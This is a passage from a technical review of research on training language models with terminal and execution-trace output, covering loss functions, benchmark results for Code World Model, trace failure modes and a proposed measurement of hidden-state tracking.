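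Zhang and colleagues partly break down their fine-tuned models' gains by type of text. The largest early gain came from predicting the identical header that begins every terminal message in their data. Predictions of shell prompts, error lines and other text improved too, so the models learned more than the header. But error messages are also formulaic, and none of these categories isolates the tokens that depend on a hidden change.

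Their benchmark results are also unclear. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter model trained on output succeeded in 7.2% of attempts, compared with 5.6% for the one trained only on commands. At 8 billion parameters, training on output lowered single-attempt success from 12.3% to 11.0% but raised the chance of solving a task at least once in 16 attempts from 23.6% to 27.0%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit to the model having learned what commands do, so that it continues to try a wider range of useful ones.

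Two of their controls make that doubtful. In one, they paired each command with output from a different session. The model's uncertainty over its next token, measured by entropy, was almost the same as with the real output (0.702 against 0.706, and 0.683 with commands only). A model can therefore produce a wider range of commands without learning what any command does. This model succeeded less often, in 3.7% of attempts against 7.9%, so mismatched output is harmful. In the other control, they replaced the output with unrelated production logs, and success before reinforcement learning was again 7.9%. The benefit of real output appeared only after reinforcement learning, and they report no reinforcement learning runs for either control.

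The loss function may also direct too much learning to unpredictable tokens. If a model gives the correct token a probability $p$, cross-entropy pushes up that token's score with strength $1-p$. A random identifier with $p = 0.01$ therefore gets a push of 0.99 every time, even though it is unpredictable. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that such tokens took a disproportionate share of the training signal in text games and simulated web shopping. They replaced cross-entropy with the loss $1-p$, whose push is $p(1-p)$, and ignored tokens that the model already predicted confidently. Together with two other changes, this raised a small model's success rate in the household game ALFWorld from 70.0% to 77.9%.

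Their replacement for cross-entropy can weaken the training signal for tracking hidden state. A model that repeats an outdated port might also give the correct port, 443, a probability of only 0.02. Cross-entropy would then push that probability up with a strength of 0.98, while the replacement would push with a strength of about 0.02. A training loss can't distinguish a random token from one the model could have predicted by remembering an old `mv` based on the probability alone.

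### The missing measurement

The most useful figure would be the loss on only those output tokens that depend on earlier commands that print nothing. None of these studies reports it, but an experimenter with the original containers could obtain it by changing one such command in a recorded session and running both versions from the same starting state. Any later output that differs depends on that command, except for values such as times and process numbers, which vary between runs anyway. Running the same version twice would identify those values.

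In the nine-command session, the original history $h$ sets the port to 443 in line 3, and the altered history $h'$ sets it to 8080. At the token after `port=` in line 9, one can compute

$$D = \log\frac{p(443\mid h)}{p(8080\mid h)} - \log\frac{p(443\mid h')}{p(8080\mid h')}$$

$D$ is 0 for a model that ignores line 3, even if the model generally assigns 443 a high probability because that port is common, and it is large and positive for a model that tracks the file through the move. The experimenter should also record the probability of 80, the outdated value, because a model could have a high $D$ and still put most of its probability there.

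Comparing $D$ before reinforcement learning, after GRPO and after ECHO would show what the model learned from the extra loss. If cross-entropy fell but $D$ didn't change, the model learned formats and common outputs. If $D$ rose, the model's predictions became more consistent with the hidden state, and patching at the `mv` command could test whether it uses a stored representation.

Existing results come close to this but don't replace it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports gains on output that depends on earlier changes, but its models wrote out their reasoning first. Siems and colleagues trained a small transformer on Python sessions with an ordinary next-token loss that included the printed values, and it still lost track of the variables when prints became rare. So adding output to the loss is not always enough to make a model track variables, at least for a model of that size on a task that hard.

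### Code World Model

A different approach is to put the hidden state into the training text. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter transformer trained on eight trillion tokens of general text and code, then on five trillion more. Of those five trillion, 30% came from new collections that include two kinds of execution record.

The first kind is the Python trace. The team ran more than 120 million functions and recorded the local variables at each line. For three simple lines, a trace contains roughly this:

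| Line | Variables afterwards |
|---|---|
| `x = 3` | x: 3 |
| `y = x * 2` | x: .., y: 6 |
| `x = y + 1` | x: 7, y: .. |

Two dots mean a value hasn't changed. To find the current value of `x`, a model only has to look up the last one written, which attention does well. The traces leave out global variables and anything the program does outside its own memory, so when a function deletes a file, its variables don't show the deletion.

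The other kind is closer to a shell transcript. An AI agent edited files and ran commands in 3,150 code repositories, producing three million sessions. The team kept the failed sessions so that the model could learn how environments respond. They applied the loss to the agent's actions and to a random half of the terminal outputs, masking the rest because the outputs varied so little.

The team trained 8-billion-parameter models on different data mixtures to see what each collection contributed. Each row of the table adds one kind of data to the row above.

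| Data added | Program outputs predicted | Loss on agent sessions | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 0.39 | 14.6% |
| GitHub pull requests | 44.6% | 0.37 | 18.6% |
| Python traces | 73.9% | 0.38 | 18.4% |
| Agent sessions | 74.5% | 0.29 | 22.1% |

The program outputs come from CruxEval, the set of short Python functions mentioned earlier. The bugs come from SWE-bench Verified, which the models attempted after further fine-tuning. Training on Python traces raised output prediction scores by 29 points but left the models no better at predicting agent sessions or fixing bugs. Learning how variables change inside a function apparently did little to help the models keep track of files in a repository.

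The agent sessions helped with both of those, but they contain commands and edits as well as terminal output. The comparison doesn't include a run on the same sessions with the output masked from the loss, so it can't show how much of the gain came from predicting output.

### The same model with and without a trace

CWM allows a direct comparison between state that a model writes down and state that it must work out internally. The team asked the finished model to predict the return values of CruxEval functions in four ways.

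| How the model answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| Jumps straight to the return value, in trace format | 58.1% |
| Answers an ordinary question directly | 66.6% |
| Writes the full trace first | 87.7% |
| Reasons in ordinary language first | 94.3% |

Writing the trace scored 21 points higher than the better of the two direct methods. The model gets most lines of Python right one at a time, but it can't always combine them in a single pass. Ordinary reasoning scored higher still, although it used more than twice as many tokens, so the benefit of writing out the steps doesn't depend on the strict format.

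Trace training may also have improved the model's performance without a trace. The increase from 44.6% to 73.9% in the smaller models would be good evidence of this if they answered directly. But 73.9% is higher than the 66.6% that the finished, much larger model scored with direct answers, so the two tests may have had different requirements.

### Where the traces fail

Writing out every change takes a lot of text. Rahmani gave CWM a budget of 8,000 tokens per program and found that 4.1% of its traces on the HumanEval benchmark hit that limit before the program finished, almost as many as the 4.5% that gave a wrong answer. Most of the programs were short, but a loop over a long string adds lines to the trace for every character.

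String outputs made up 46% of the answers on CruxEval but 73% of the remaining errors. To test whether the structure of the programs caused these errors, Rahmani nested simple functions inside one another. With numbers, lists and other non-string values, CWM got all 70 programs right at a depth of five. With strings, its accuracy fell from 75% at a depth of two to 25% at a depth of five, though it was right about 95% of the time on single calls. If errors were independent, all five calls would be correct 79% of the time at that rate.

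Rahmani attributes this to tokenization. The separator `-.` is one token on its own, but in `a-.-.b` the same characters are split into different tokens, so the model can't find the separator by matching. This could be a serious weakness for shells, because file names, paths and most file contents are strings. Copying a path from one command to the next should be easier than transforming it, but commands such as `sed` and `basename` transform text.

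The third kind of failure appeared in the permutation test described earlier, when CWM had to copy out each command itself. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, usually because the model wrote a command that wasn't the next one in the program, and every state after that was wrong.

This failure suggests a limit of written state that Rahmani doesn't discuss. A trace lists the variables but not a line number, so the model must work out its place in the program at every step, which is easy to get wrong when dozens of lines look alike. The model may therefore have handled the written variables well but lost track of its place, which the trace doesn't record.

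### Written state and internal state

The shell equivalent of a Python trace would print the full file tree after every command. As with written reasoning, a model would then need only the previous tree and one command to predict the next tree. A low loss on such text is weak evidence of internal tracking, because the state is already written in the text. Siems and colleagues printed only part of the state in their sessions because a full printout would let the model ignore everything before it.

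Ordinary transcripts, by contrast, rarely print the state. A model therefore has to infer it, but training seldom rewards the model for doing so because the state is rarely in the text it predicts. Nobody has yet shown that training on transcripts that print the state helps a model track state in transcripts that don't. One could test this by training a model on shell sessions with the file tree printed after each command, then removing the trees and measuring $D$.

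Editing a trace would show whether a model relies on what it has written. In the three-line example, an experimenter could change `y: 6` to `y: 9` after the second line and let the model continue. If it then gives `x` as 10, it is reading the state from the trace. If it gives 7, it has recomputed `y` from the program. The failures Rahmani describes suggest that CWM would answer 10, because after a wrong command its later states followed from the written mistake and didn't return to what the program implied.
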